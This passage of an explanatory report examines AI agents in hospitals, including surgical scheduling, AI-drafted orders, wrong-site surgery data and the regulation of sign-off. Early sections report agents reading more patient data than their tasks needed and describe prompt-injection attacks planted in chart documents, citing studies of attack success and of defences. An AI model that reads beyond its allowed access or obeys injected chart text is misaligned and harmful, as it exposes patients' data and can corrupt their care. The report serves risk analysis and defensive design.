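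Agents that completed more tasks generally read more than they needed, though not always. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each completed about 86% of tasks, but GPT-5.1 fetched excess data in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 52%. The researchers tried a privacy instruction on five models, and it reduced excess access by less than half in each. The models are older than those in the silent access study, and the researchers designed the cases to offer unnecessary data, so the percentages do not predict how often a current hospital agent would read more than it needs.

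### Instructions hidden in the chart

An agent also reads text from people who are not its users. A chart can contain letters from other hospitals, scanned documents and messages from the patient, and Xu warns that any of these could carry instructions to the model. The model receives both its own instructions and the chart as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart.

Security researchers call this prompt injection. The review *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines it as input that a model interprets as instructions rather than data. An attacker can type the input directly or place it in a document that the agent later retrieves. Lee, Banerjee and Lee did not test injected text in charts, and all the pressure in their experiment came from the user's request.

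The danger grows when the agent can also write. Suppose a tampered letter falsely states that the hip patient's surgeon has already stopped her anticoagulant, and an agent accepts this. If the agent can only read, it produces a wrong summary, which the surgeon can check against the patient's medication orders. If it can change live orders, it might cancel the drug before anyone sees the summary. If it can file notes, it might repeat the false statement in the chart, where staff may trust the agent's note more than the original letter. If it can send messages, it could also send out whatever else it has read, which is another reason to limit what it can read.

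*AgentSys* (2026) adds that the user need not do anything wrong, because an ordinary request to fetch the document is enough. BJGP Life's *Prompt injection attacks* describes the kind of agent this matters for, one that can access a patient's record, processes incoming letters and makes arrangements automatically.

Tests of models on medical tasks from 2025 and 2026 suggest that they are easy to mislead in this way. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues altered patients' messages to three small commercial models. The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of 108 altered conversations, compared with 4 of 108 unaltered ones. In a smaller check with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 14 of 15 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. However, the altered text was in the user's message, and a model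 might treat a document in a chart differently.

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) compared harmful text in the user's question with harmful text in a retrieved document, across 13 models. The benchmark has 9,697 medical cases, of which 1,226 contain an attack. A larger share of the resulting failures was of moderate severity when the text was in a retrieved document. A language model graded the harm, and the results for retrieved documents depended partly on which model did the grading.

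In the closest test to a tampered chart, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (*The Model Knows Better*, 2026) added one misleading passage to the case descriptions in medical licensing questions. Depending on the model and the system, this changed 22% to 61% of previously correct answers to the wrong answer the attacker wanted. Systems in which several agents discuss a case were not consistently safer, because every agent read the same passage.

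Existing defences worked better against explicit commands than against text that resembled a colleague's clinical opinion. But when Sakib and colleagues separately asked the same models whether the patient's symptoms and test results supported the passage, the models rejected it in 84% to 89% of the cases where they had followed it. A defence based on this check reduced the attack success rate to between 4% and 7%. The researchers tested two openly available models, neither among the strongest now in use.

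All these experiments begin with text that an attacker has already inserted, so they do not measure how often attackers succeed in inserting text into real charts.

*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) tested tighter permissions, combined with other safeguards, in an application that writes medical reports. One type of attack placed instructions in the free-text fields of patient encounters. Giving each agent only the tools and data it needed, along with the other safeguards, cut the success rate of these attacks from 42% to 25%. Across all the types of attack tested, the success rate of those aimed at something outside the report, such as disclosing data or misusing a tool, fell from 21.7% to 2.5%. Kearns grouped the attacks this way only after seeing the results, and the study cannot separate the effect of permissions from that of the other changes.

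Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 changed the diagnosis in the report. Writing a diagnosis was part of the agent's job, so restricting its permissions could not prevent this. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* argues that an injected instruction fails if it requires authority the agent lacks, however persuasive the text is. If so, injected text could not make a read-only agent stop the hip patient's anticoagulant or move her operation, but it could still make the agent give her surgeon a wrong summary.

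## What a wrong change to a surgical booking or plan can do

An agent with the right permission could move an operation almost instantly by updating one entry in the theatre system. But the hospital has usually already arranged many other things around that entry. Some of these arrangements are in other systems, some on paper, and some only in the patient's memory.

### Moving the hip replacement two days earlier

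Suppose the hip replacement is due on a Thursday afternoon, and the patient takes the anticoagulant apixaban twice a day. Patients whose kidneys work well are usually advised to skip the drug for two full days before major surgery, so the pre-operative clinic has told her to take her last tablet on Monday evening.

On a Friday, an agent with write access to the surgical schedule predicts that the following Thursday's list will overrun. It swaps a woman on that list with a man due to have a shorter knee operation on Tuesday morning. Both lists should now finish on time.

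She should now take her last tablet on Saturday evening. If she hears about the new date but not about when to stop the tablets, she will keep taking them until Monday evening and arrive on Tuesday with the drug still active in her blood. She could bleed heavily during the operation. A spinal anaesthetic would also be dangerous, because bleeding next to the spinal cord can cause paralysis. Routine clotting tests don't reliably detect apixaban, so the team depends on someone asking when she took the last tablet.

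Someone will probably ask, and the team will then postpone the operation. Her old Thursday slot would still suit her, since she took her last tablet on Monday as first planned, but the knee patient now has it. If the next free date is three weeks away, she will have to restart the drug and stop it again, with a second period of higher stroke risk.

The swap can also upset other arrangements:

| Arrangement | What can go wrong on Tuesday | Where the information usually is |
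|---|---|---|
| Fasting | Her instructions are for an afternoon operation, so she eats breakfast. Under anaesthesia, food in the stomach can get into the lungs. | A letter at her home |
| Consent | She loses a Wednesday appointment at which she meant to ask her last questions. A different surgeon may have to go through consent again. | The consent form and the clinic's diary |
| Implants | The manufacturer is delivering a loan set on Wednesday, and staff must sterilise it first. | Theatre stores and the supplier's system |
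| Blood | The laboratory needs a recent sample to match blood for her, and more time if she has unusual antibodies. | The laboratory system |
| Anaesthesia review | The anaesthetist is waiting for a heart scan on Wednesday morning. | The anaesthetist's notes and the imaging bookings |
| Staff | Her surgeon works at another hospital on Tuesdays, or nobody on the Tuesday team knows this type of implant. | Staff rotas |
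| The knee patient | If he also takes apixaban and follows his original letter, he goes four days without it instead of two. | His own chart |

The swap in the last row is awkward for an agent that can open only one patient's chart at a time, like Duke's Scout, because it involves at least two patients.

A booking clerk doesn't know all of this either, but finds out by phoning the surgeon's secretary, the pre-operative clinic and the patient. These calls work as a safety check even if nobody designed them as one. An agent could make the same enquiries, but someone would first have to list what a booking depends on, and each extra system the agent consulted would widen its access.

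Sean Kelly, chief medical officer at Imprivata, argues that no workflow in health care is purely administrative. In his example, an agent books an ultrasound of a swollen leg for the following week, but the swelling comes from a blood clot, which travels to the patient's lungs before the appointment. The example shows that a booking can be correct in every field and still be too late. Kelly gives no figures for how often this happens, and Imprivata has a commercial interest in such warnings because it sells software that controls access to hospital systems.

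### Entering the wrong side

Now suppose the agent can edit the booking request, which holds part of the surgical plan. The patient's older letters mention arthritis in both hips, and the agent enters a right hip replacement instead of a left one. The theatre list now shows the wrong side, so staff may put up the wrong X-ray, set out the room the wrong way round and position her for surgery on the wrong hip.

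Several people still have a chance to notice the error. A nurse compares the operating list with the consent form the patient signed in clinic. The surgeon asks the patient which hip it is before marking the skin. Just before the first incision, the team pauses for a time-out to confirm the patient, procedure, side and site aloud.

These checks work by comparing sources that different people produced separately. If the agent also drafts the consent form using the side from its own booking, both documents will list the right hip and the nurse will find no discrepancy. An agent that can write to several documents can repeat the same error in all of them. People also do this when they copy and paste, but an agent could do it in every document within seconds. Nobody seems to have measured this risk, though it follows fairly directly from how the checks work. The X-rays remain an independent source,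 and so does the patient if someone asks her before she is sedated.

### How often bookings are wrong

*Characteristics and costs of surgical scheduling errors* (2012) found that staff at one institution reported 151 booking errors in 17,606 operations (0.86%) between January and July 2011. The true rate was probably higher, since staff rarely report every error. Of the reported errors, 55 bookings had the wrong side, 38 were incomplete and 25 had the wrong surgical approach. Theatre nurses said that incomplete and wrong-approach bookings caused the longest delays, averaging 20 minutes and costing at least $320 each.

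Pennsylvania requires its hospitals and surgical centres to report patient safety events, including near misses. Taylor and Yonash (2024), in *Risk Factors for Wrong-Site Surgery*, found 1,166 reports over four years that described an error in the schedule, the consent form or both. The schedule was wrong in 66% of them, including the 10% in which both were wrong. Cases with both documents wrong are perhaps the most worrying, because the documents may match. The error concerned the side in 69% of all 1,166 reports and the procedure in 24%.

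The Joint Commission, an American organisation that accredits hospitals, ran a project on wrong-site surgery at eight hospitals and surgical centres. The Hospitalist reports that in 39% of cases, the project found that staff had made an error during scheduling that raised the risk of wrong-site surgery. A plausible reason, given by Mark Chassin of the Joint Commission, is that the person who supplies the booking details typically works in the surgeon's office and often has no direct affiliation with the hospital.

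*Reducing the Risks of Wrong-Site Surgery* (Health Research & Educational Trust and Joint Commission Center for Transforming Healthcare, 2014) reports that the eight sites found schedulers accepting bookings by phone with nothing in writing, and booking forms with crossings-out and unapproved abbreviations. After the sites tightened these practices, the number of cases with an identifiable risk at the scheduling stage fell by 46%. The project counted risks because wrong-site operations are too rare for one hospital to measure a change in them.

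It is uncertain how rare such errors are. *Wrong-Site, Wrong-Procedure, and Wrong-Patient Surgery*, a primer from the US government agency AHRQ's PSNet, cites an estimate of about one in 112,000 operations. In *Wrong-Site Surgery*, Taylor, Quesenberry and Yonash (2026) counted 664 events at 237 Pennsylvania facilities between 2015 and 2024, including events outside operating theatres.

A rough comparison suggests that staff catch nearly all wrong-side bookings. At the institution in the 2012 study, about one booking in 320 had the wrong side. Even if wrong-site operations were ten times as common as the estimate of one in 112,000, and all of them began with a wrong-side booking, staff would be catching about 97% of wrong-side bookings. The two figures come from different places and use different definitions, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

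The few errors that aren't caught can do serious damage. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025) covers 127 wrong surgeries, of which 86 were at the wrong site, including 48 on the wrong side. No patients died, but 36% of the surgeries caused severe permanent harm and 51% caused severe temporary harm. Hospitals report to the Joint Commission voluntarily, so these figures can't be used to calculate a rate, and hospitals may be more likely to report the worst cases. In Pennsylvania, where reporting is mandatory, *Wrong-Site Surgery in Pennsylvania During 2015–2019* (Yonash and Taylor, 2020) found temporary or permanent harm in 278 of 368 events (76%).

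None of these studies shows what share of completed wrong-site operations began with a wrong booking. Among the contributing factors in the Joint Commission's 2024 review, staff not following procedures accounted for 12%, a missing or incomplete time-out for 10%, and incomplete information in the EHR for only 2%. Most likely, wrong bookings are a common hazard, and patients are harmed mainly when the later checks also fail.

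The same checks may also catch an agent's occasional slips, which could be an argument for giving agents write access. But an agent that misreads one kind of letter could misread it for every patient, whereas a clerk's mistakes are mostly unrelated to each other. Staff may also check the agent's bookings less carefully after finding them right for months.

### What site marking and the time-out catch

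In 2004, the Joint Commission introduced the Universal Protocol, which requires staff to verify the details before surgery, mark the site and hold a time-out. Clarke, Johnston and Finley (2007), in *Getting Surgery Right*, found 427 reports of wrong procedures and near misses in Pennsylvania from June 2004 to December 2006. Staff had started a wrong procedure in 174 of these cases and completed it in 83 of those. The other 253 were near misses. A formal time-out failed to prevent the error in 31 cases, according to *The 5th anniversary of the "Universal Protocol"*.

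The checks are good at finding sources that disagree, provided someone compares them. *Perspectives in Pediatric Ambulatory Anesthesia* describes a four-year-old scheduled for surgery on the left side in 2014. The clinic notes and consent form were correct, but the surgeon marked the right side, the parents confirmed it, and two checklists missed the mismatch. The anaesthetist then numbed the right side. The team noticed the error at the surgical time-out, numbed the left side and operated there. The centre later changed its checklist to require the anaesthetist to compare the side with both the consent form and the mark.

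In this case the time-out prevented a wrong operation but came too late to prevent a wrong injection. Nerve blocks and pain injections made up 33% of the wrong-side cases in the Joint Commission's 2024 review. Teams can hold a separate time-out before a nerve block, but some of the eight sites in the Joint Commission Center's project did this inconsistently or not at all. The project also found that some teams did the time-out from memory, without the original documents, and that a skin preparation washed off the surgeon's mark.

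Estimates of how many errors the checks can prevent vary. *Can the surgical checklist reduce the risk of wrong site surgery* analysed 133 orthopaedic incidents from a national reporting system in 2008. Reviewers judged that a surgical checklist could have prevented 10 of the 12 incidents that caused harm, but only 18 of the 121 near misses. The figure for harmful incidents is more relevant here because staff had, by definition, caught the near misses another way, but it is based on just 12 cases. In Relias Media's *Wrong-site surgeries seen as rare, preventable*, the surgeon Mary Kwaan estimated that the protocol could prevent 62% of errors, and only if it was diligently enforced.

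Neither check would reliably find the mistake in the moved hip replacement. One surgical centre in the project cut its time-out to the patient, procedure, side and site, to keep it short and hold everyone's attention. All four would be correct on Tuesday morning, so whether anyone discovered the apixaban would depend on an earlier conversation with a nurse or anaesthetist.

An agent with read-only access could help with these checks. In a study of closed malpractice claims that The Joint Commission summarised in 2023, failure to review the medical records contributed to 41.4% of wrong-site cases. Rhode Island Hospital, one of the eight sites, contacts the surgeon's office 48 hours before surgery if a patient's documents disagree or are incomplete. At that point, the agent could compare the clinic letter, consent form, imaging report and booking and tell staff about any mismatch. This would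 add a check, as long as the agent had not written any of the documents.

### Who sets the schedule when software predicts the time

Hospitals have used machine learning in surgical scheduling for some years, mostly to predict how long each operation will take. *Effect of a Predictive Model on Planned Surgical Duration Accuracy* (Strömblad, Baxter-King and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of this use in 683 patients who had colorectal or gynaecological surgery at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York between April and June 2018. The trial predates language-model agents, but it is useful because it measured what happened to patients.

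Staff set the schedule, and the model determined only the planned duration. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced in Veeva's *Improving Planned Surgical Case Duration Accuracy*, the scheduling office gave each case a start time and a room. In the control group, the office also checked whether the default duration looked far too short or too long. In the other group, the model calculated a new duration at 3 a.m. the day before surgery. It did not choose who had an operation or on which day.

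Strömblad and colleagues found that the planned duration of surgery was wrong by an average of 59.3 minutes in the control group and 49.5 minutes with the model, which is still a large error. For patients whose operation followed another one, the average delay fell from 49.4 to 16.3 minutes. The fall was much larger in colorectal surgery (from 70.2 to 7.8 minutes) than in gynaecology (from 36.9 to 20.2). Surgeons did not wait longer between cases. The trial took place at one cancer centre and lasted less than three months.

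Another single-centre randomised trial, *A statistical model-driven surgical case scheduling system improves multiple measures*, compared durations from a regression model with historical averages and found that the model made the operating suite more efficient. Later studies have mostly tested predictions without randomising patients. *Development and Evaluation of an Operative Case Length Prediction Model* (Rosenthal, Perron and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at the University of Pennsylvania that reduced the average error from 51.8 minutes with the EHR's built-in estimate to 39.6 minutes. The study compared only predictions, so it can't show whether patients would have waited less.

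Duke University Hospital uses a model to help its schedulers predict how long surgeries will take. Over 33,815 cases, it helped them predict 3.4% more cases to within 20% of the actual length, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Duke Health's algorithm can reduce surgical scheduling errors*. Medical Xpress (2023) puts the potential overtime savings at about $79,000 over four months, which is modest for a large hospital.

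There is also evidence that human control can make a schedule worse. A group led by a Dr. Elsaqa tried to stop staff at three hospitals from changing the EHR's predicted operation times. Physician's Weekly (2024) reports that the share of predictions changed fell from 19.8% to 7.6%, while the share of operations scheduled accurately rose from 41.7% to 47.9%. Operations also overran less often. The researchers compared about 4,200 operations before the trial with about 4,600 during it and had no control group, so other changes could have contributed.

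According to Wolters Kluwer's (2024) account of the study, some surgeons changed the predictions because they did not trust them to reflect complex cases, and some may have shortened them to fit extra patients onto a full list. Distrusting a prediction can be good judgement about a particular patient, but shortening it to add a case makes the list look feasible when it isn't. An agent without that incentive might do better. This is a fair argument for letting software fill in the planned duration, but not for letting it set or change the date of the operation, because predicting how long an operation will take doesn't account for arrangements like those disrupted when the hip patient was moved.

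### Software that proposes an implant

Surgeons already use software to prepare parts of the surgical plan. For a hip replacement, the software typically measures the joint on an X-ray or CT scan, lays outlines of the available implants over the image, and proposes a size and position. The surgeon can change both before approving the plan. Staff then use the approved plan to make sure the right implants are in theatre.

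After approving a plan, the surgeon can often still correct a small error in the proposed implant size. During the operation, they usually test the fit with trial components and can choose a neighbouring size if theatre has it. This test may not reveal that the plan names the wrong side, because an implant can also fit the healthy hip. Eye surgery has no trial fitting, which may be one reason lenses accounted for eight of the roughly 11 wrong implants in the Joint Commission's 2024 review.

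*AI in the OR* (Congdon, 2026) describes similar uses in spinal surgery, where AI automates measurements and helps surgeons relate earlier scans to the patient on the table. Congdon argues that the surgeon should still make the final decision, and notes that it is still unsettled whether the surgeon or the manufacturer is liable when an autonomous system fails. The surgeon's approval at least makes clear who chose the plan but, as with a draft order, it protects the patient only if the surgeon really checks the plan.

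### Four reasons for withholding access

Hospitals can have four separate reasons for keeping an agent from changing plans and schedules, and these do not apply equally to both.

| Reason | Surgical plan | Surgical schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of an error | Strong for the side, procedure and anticoagulant; weaker for an implant size that the surgeon can test | Strong for the date; weak for the planned duration |
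| Hidden dependencies | Moderate | Very strong |
| Difficulty of reversal | Low until staff act on the entry; after the incision, the harm may be permanent | Rises as soon as patients and staff act on the new date |
| Accountability | Very strong | Moderate |

The argument that wrong bookings are too harmful to let an agent make bookings depends partly on how often the agent makes mistakes. If an agent entered the wrong side in one booking in 10,000, and clerks did so in one in 320, keeping the agent out would be hard to defend on severity alone. The hospital would also need to know whether later checks caught the agent's errors as often as the clerks'.

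Hidden dependencies are the main reason to protect the schedule, and predicting operation lengths accurately does not remove them. The agent in the example may have predicted both lengths perfectly. The hospital could reduce the problem by recording the dependencies in a form that software can check. For instance, the software could block any change of date until the pre-operative clinic has confirmed a new stop date for the anticoagulant. The hospital would need such a rule for every row of the earlier table, including the rows that depend on a letter at the patient's home.

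Restoring an entry after a wrong change is easy. *Descriptive study of case scheduling and cancellations within 1 week* (2012) used a hospital's log of timestamped changes to reconstruct its surgical schedule as it had stood on earlier days. But restoring the entry can't undo a tablet the patient has already taken, or give the patient back a slot that someone else has arranged time off work to use. A change made two months before surgery is therefore much easier to reverse than one made on the Friday before, and a hospital could reasonably set different rules for the two.

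Accountability matters most for the plan. The patient agreed to a left hip replacement after talking to a surgeon, who is professionally responsible for that advice. Changing the procedure or side requires another such conversation, however accurate the agent is. The schedule is less clear-cut, because clerks without clinical training already change it under the hospital's rules, and some hospitals let agents book clinic appointments. Kelly asks who would answer for an agent's scheduling decision, and lists the ordering physician, the usual scheduler, the health system, the vendor and the team that configured the agent. A hospital can settle much of this by naming a responsible person before it grants access, but it can't decide by itself how a court would divide the liability.

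## AI-drafted orders that take effect only when a clinician signs

The simplest way for a hospital to name a responsible person is to let an agent draft an order, also called a pended order, and have a clinician sign it. Epic and Oracle Health now both offer this design. Together they held more than 70% of the US hospital market in a 2022 study cited by HealthDay (2026). Oracle extended its Clinical AI Agent from notes to orders on 2 February 2026. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Epic released AI Charting two days later.

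### From the consultation to the laboratory

Suppose the hip patient sees her surgeon a few weeks before the operation, and an agent listens. The surgeon asks for a full blood count, a new X-ray and a follow-up appointment, and tells her to take her last apixaban tablet on the Monday evening before surgery. In Oracle's system, the blood test would go through five stages:

1. The agent drafts the order from the conversation. Oracle (2026) names laboratory tests, imaging, new and refilled prescriptions, and follow-up appointments among the orders it can draft.
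2. The draft joins a list called "Needs Attention". According to Oracle's manual, AI-generated items on this list carry a label and start in a "Draft" or "Proposed" state. The manual describes such items in general and does not name the Clinical AI Agent.
3. The surgeon opens the order, deals with any warnings about interactions and fills in missing details.
4. The surgeon selects "Sign". As Oracle's *Sign an Individual Order* explains, the order then leaves the list and joins the patient's existing orders.
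5. The laboratory acts on it.

A clinician can sign an order some time before it is released. Penn Medicine's *HUP CHPS Ravdin Unit Ordering* (2024) describes a research unit where clinicians sign orders ahead of a visit and a nurse releases them when the patient arrives. A hospital could do the same before surgery, which would give the nurse a chance to notice any change in the patient's circumstances.

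Oracle's agent completes orders using the patient's order history, the physician's favourites and the hospital's preferences, so a draft may contain details that nobody mentioned in the room. This makes the draft harder to review than it looks, because the surgeon can't check those details by remembering the conversation.

The draft may also leave out an order the patient needs. Oracle's announcement doesn't mention orders to stop a drug. If the agent drafted the blood test, the X-ray and the appointment but no order to stop apixaban, the surgeon would see three correct orders and might sign them without noticing that a fourth was missing.

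Epic's product works similarly, though the company has published less about the signing step. Epic's launch post describes a feature that drafts the note and "queues up orders based on the conversation". Corey Miller, a vice president at Epic, said in *Epic Ambient AI Charting Released and More Updates on Epic’s AI Solutions* (2026) that the suggestions draw on what the patient has had before and on what is clinically indicated.

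Hospitals that use Epic already have rules for signing orders. In Alberta's health system, Connect Care sends most orders for action as soon as a clinician signs them, but some trainee and high-risk orders need a second signature first. A clinician who isn't ready to decide can save an order without signing it. Alberta Health Services tells clinicians to sign only if they are confident that they understand and intend every element of the order, including any decision support it triggers. This standard is demanding when someone else wrote the order, and it makes sense to apply it to orders that software drafts too.

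### What each company automates

Both companies have extended their products since February. In August 2026, Oracle added suggested billing codes, dictation and chart review, and stated that clinicians remain responsible for reviewing, editing and signing all documentation (Oracle, 2026). Epic's charting tool was live at seven organisations at launch, according to TechTarget. Epic told Fierce Healthcare that clinicians in more than 70 specialties were using it by August (*Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*, 2026).

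The companies' own descriptions divide the work like this:

| Task | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Visit notes, both companies | Listens and drafts the note | Reviews and corrects it |
| Orders, Oracle | Drafts orders and fills in details | Reviews and approves them |
| Orders, Epic | Queues suggested orders | Decides which to place |
| Billing codes, Oracle | Suggests codes from the conversation | Confirms them before submission |
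| Records from other organisations, Oracle | Can write some entries straight into the chart | Reconciles entries where necessary |

The last row concerns ordinary data exchange, not an AI agent. For customers with Oracle's Seamless Exchange service, outside information can enter the allergy, medication and problem lists "without user actions", according to Oracle's user guide (2026). So a hospital that requires a signature on every AI-drafted order may still have unsigned information in the chart that the agent reads.

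Neither Epic nor Oracle treats a clinician's approval as a permanent requirement for every task. Epic's *Real Results Right Now* predicts that Penny, the company's billing assistant, will complete coding sessions and submit appeals independently within limits each organisation sets. Epic is also testing Agent Factory, a platform on which hospitals can build agents that act across several workflows, and expects to make it widely available in 2027. Oracle's product page describes managing waiting lists and aligning clinicians' schedules as planned functions.

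Oracle's February announcement does not list surgical bookings among its order types, and Epic's launch post doesn't list any order types. Oracle's *Medications and Orders 26.04.01* removed surgery requests from the main orders page and its search results, which makes it less likely that someone will sign one in a batch of blood tests. However, Oracle classifies the change as purely visual, so it isn't evidence that software cannot alter a surgery request by another route.

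### The law behind the signature

US hospital rules, the policy of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on decision support, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act are relevant to this design. None of them forbids an agent from changing a surgical plan or schedule, but state law and a hospital's own bylaws and contracts may be stricter.

US hospitals that treat Medicare patients must meet federal conditions of participation. One of these, 42 CFR 482.24, requires every order to have a date and time. The practitioner who gave the order, or another practitioner responsible for the patient, must also authenticate it promptly, which means confirming in writing or electronically that they take responsibility for it.

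Because the regulation requires orders to be signed "promptly" rather than beforehand, a nurse can act on a spoken order in an emergency and the doctor can sign it later. The same regulation lets hospitals use standing orders and protocols, as long as medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders have approved them and a practitioner authenticates each resulting order. Northwestern Medicine's *Epic News and Insights July 2025* (2025) describes a system that automatically orders isolation precautions when someone orders a test for measles or tuberculosis. The federal rule therefore makes a practitioner responsible for each order, but whether an AI-drafted order waits for a signature depends on the software's design and the hospital's policy.

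In its guidance for inspectors, the agency that runs Medicare does not count an entry as authenticated when a practitioner merely fails to reject it within a set time. A hospital therefore couldn't treat an AI-drafted order as signed just because the clinician hasn't responded within 24 hours.

The federal conditions require a completed consent form in the patient's chart before surgery, except in an emergency. They also require an up-to-date operating room register. If an agent changed the hip patient's procedure or side, her consent form would be wrong, and the hospital could not lawfully proceed on that basis. The conditions do not require a human to enter or move a booking.

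**FDA policy.** The FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software. A US law of 2016 exempts decision support software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

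The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. The agency now tolerates software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. Earlier guidance had favoured a list of options. The change matters for draft orders because they usually propose only one option.

How the exemption applies to these products is partly open to interpretation. A draft that only records the surgeon's spoken request for a blood count is hardly a recommendation. A dose the agent fills in from earlier prescriptions is closer to one, and the surgeon would need to see where the dose came from.

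An agent that stopped the anticoagulant by itself would not be making a recommendation to anyone, so this exemption would not cover it. The software could still be sold, but the FDA could require a review first. The FDA has less authority over scheduling, because the 2016 law separately exempts software for administrative support, including appointment schedules. An agent that rescheduled a hip replacement might count as administrative, even though the change could mean the patient has surgery with an active anticoagulant in her blood.

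HealthDay quotes Raj Ratwani, who studies how people interact with technology at the hospital system MedStar Health, as saying that no federal safeguard is in place to vet the tools that draft notes. A proposed federal rule would also end requirements for developers of health-record software to test their designs on clinicians and to disclose how their AI tools work. One developer believes that companies would still have to run the tests but not report the results. The testing requirement, known as "user-centred design", matters here because a poorly designed review screen could make errors in a draft easier to miss.

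Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For remote biometric identification, the Act also generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it does not require a person to approve each action of other high-risk systems, including those used in hospitals.

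Under the Act, medical software generally counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess. An agent that drafts or changes treatment orders might well qualify, but one that only rearranges theatre bookings might not, because hospital scheduling is not on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

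### What MedAgentBrief shows about the drafts

The law assumes that the person who signs a draft has read it. One of the more careful recent studies of AI drafts in a working hospital is Stanford's pilot of MedAgentBrief, which summarizes a patient's stay for the discharge note. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes the ten-week study with 11 hospitalists on one inpatient unit.

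Each night, the tool used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a summary from the patient's history and latest note. It then worked through the earlier notes in order, cross-checked the draft and added citations. The physicians received the result by secure email and could use or ignore it, so the tool did not need to write to the record. Like SCM Navigator, it left the decision to a hospitalist.

MedAgentBrief produced 1,274 daily summaries, covering 384 discharges. Physicians used its text in 57% of the discharge documents, or about 219. They also gave safety feedback on 100 summaries:

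| Finding in the 100 rated summaries | Share |
|---|---|
| No potential for harm if left unedited | 88% |
| Something important missing | 25% |
| Something inaccurate | 20% |
| Something invented | 2% |

Physicians rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators decided it posed no risk. The missing content was mostly about stable chronic conditions, uncertainty over a diagnosis, or details that deserved more emphasis. A surgical patient's long-standing anticoagulant could easily fall into the first group.

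The researchers argue that physicians could identify the omissions during review, but the only omissions reported were those a physician had noticed. The researchers did not plant known errors or have other doctors audit the final documents, so the study can't show how many mistakes the reviewers missed. The physicians also rated only 100 of the summaries, or 8%. Even if those had been a random sample and none had been harmful, the true rate of harmful summaries could still have been as high as about 3%.

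Average scores for work exhaustion fell from 1.75 to 1.20, though two of the ten physicians who answered the survey had higher burnout scores afterwards. More than 65% of clinicians thought the tool saved time, and nearly a third estimated that it saved over 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes and was not statistically significant. Clinicians who misjudge how long their reviews take may also misjudge how thorough those reviews are.

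### How often reviewers miss a planted error

In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care* (2025), Biro, Ratwani and colleagues tested how well doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. They asked 20 primary care doctors to answer messages in a simulated inbox that supplied AI drafts, four of which contained deliberate errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors. Only one doctor dealt with all four, and the doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

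This setting closely resembles draft-and-sign because a clinician receives finished text and has to approve or correct it. But the study was small and had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies. The doctors also did not know the simulated patients. A surgeon who examined the hip patient that morning might notice a wrong side in the draft that a stranger would miss.

A randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, found a similar effect on diagnosis. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan assessed six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the advice was wrong in three of the six cases. Their diagnostic scores averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who received only correct advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage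 points.

The doctors were free to ignore the advice, and all had completed training in how to use AI, so training alone did not protect them. But the trial can't show whether doctors who get occasionally wrong advice do worse than doctors who get none, because both groups had access to ChatGPT.

The share of errors that reviewers catch matters as much as the quality of the drafts. If one draft order in 50 is wrong and reviewers miss two-thirds of the errors, one signed order in 75 will be wrong. Halving the number of faulty drafts will halve the number of faulty signed orders only if reviewers stay equally alert, and people tend to check less after a long run of correct answers.

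### A false diagnosis that passed a human check

In July 2025, Fortune reported that a patient at a London general practice was invited to diabetic eye screening although he did not have diabetes. His record contained a summary written by Annie, an AI tool from the company Anima Health. The summary listed type 2 diabetes and suspected heart disease, and referred to a "Health Hospital" on "Care Road", which does not exist.

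A person at the practice was checking the tool's output. The NHS representative told Fortune that this person noticed the mistake, was distracted, and then saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The representative called it a one-off human error. The patient came to no serious harm, but the false diagnosis had already triggered an invitation from another service.

The case is unusual because the reviewer read the draft and still let the error through. A better design might have discarded the first version once someone edited it, or shown the final text again before saving. One case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, and journalists probably never hear about most such errors.

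### When signing becomes a formality

The main objection to draft-and-sign is that a tired clinician will approve whatever is on the screen and take the blame for it, while the hospital only appears to have human control. Some software makes this kind of approval easy. Oracle's *Sign Multiple Orders* explains how to select every order on a page and choose "Sign All", or do the same by telling the Ask Oracle assistant to "Sign all orders in Needs Attention". Oracle's *Address Orders for Cosignature* describes how to approve co-signatures with a spoken or typed request, so a second signature may also take only one sentence.

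Batch signing is much older than these agents. An archived help page from the US National Institutes of Health, *How to Sign Multiple Orders for Multiple Patients*, describes a window that lists every order awaiting a clinician's signature, across all patients, and has a "Select All" button. athenahealth's *Order Sign-Off* offers a similar page. Batch signing is sensible when the clinician has already made each decision, but with AI drafts, signing may be the first time the clinician considers some of the details.

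Oracle's software shows interaction messages for the selected orders and leaves any order that isn't ready for signature unsigned on the list. These checks can catch a known drug interaction or a missing dose, but not a plausible order for the wrong hip.

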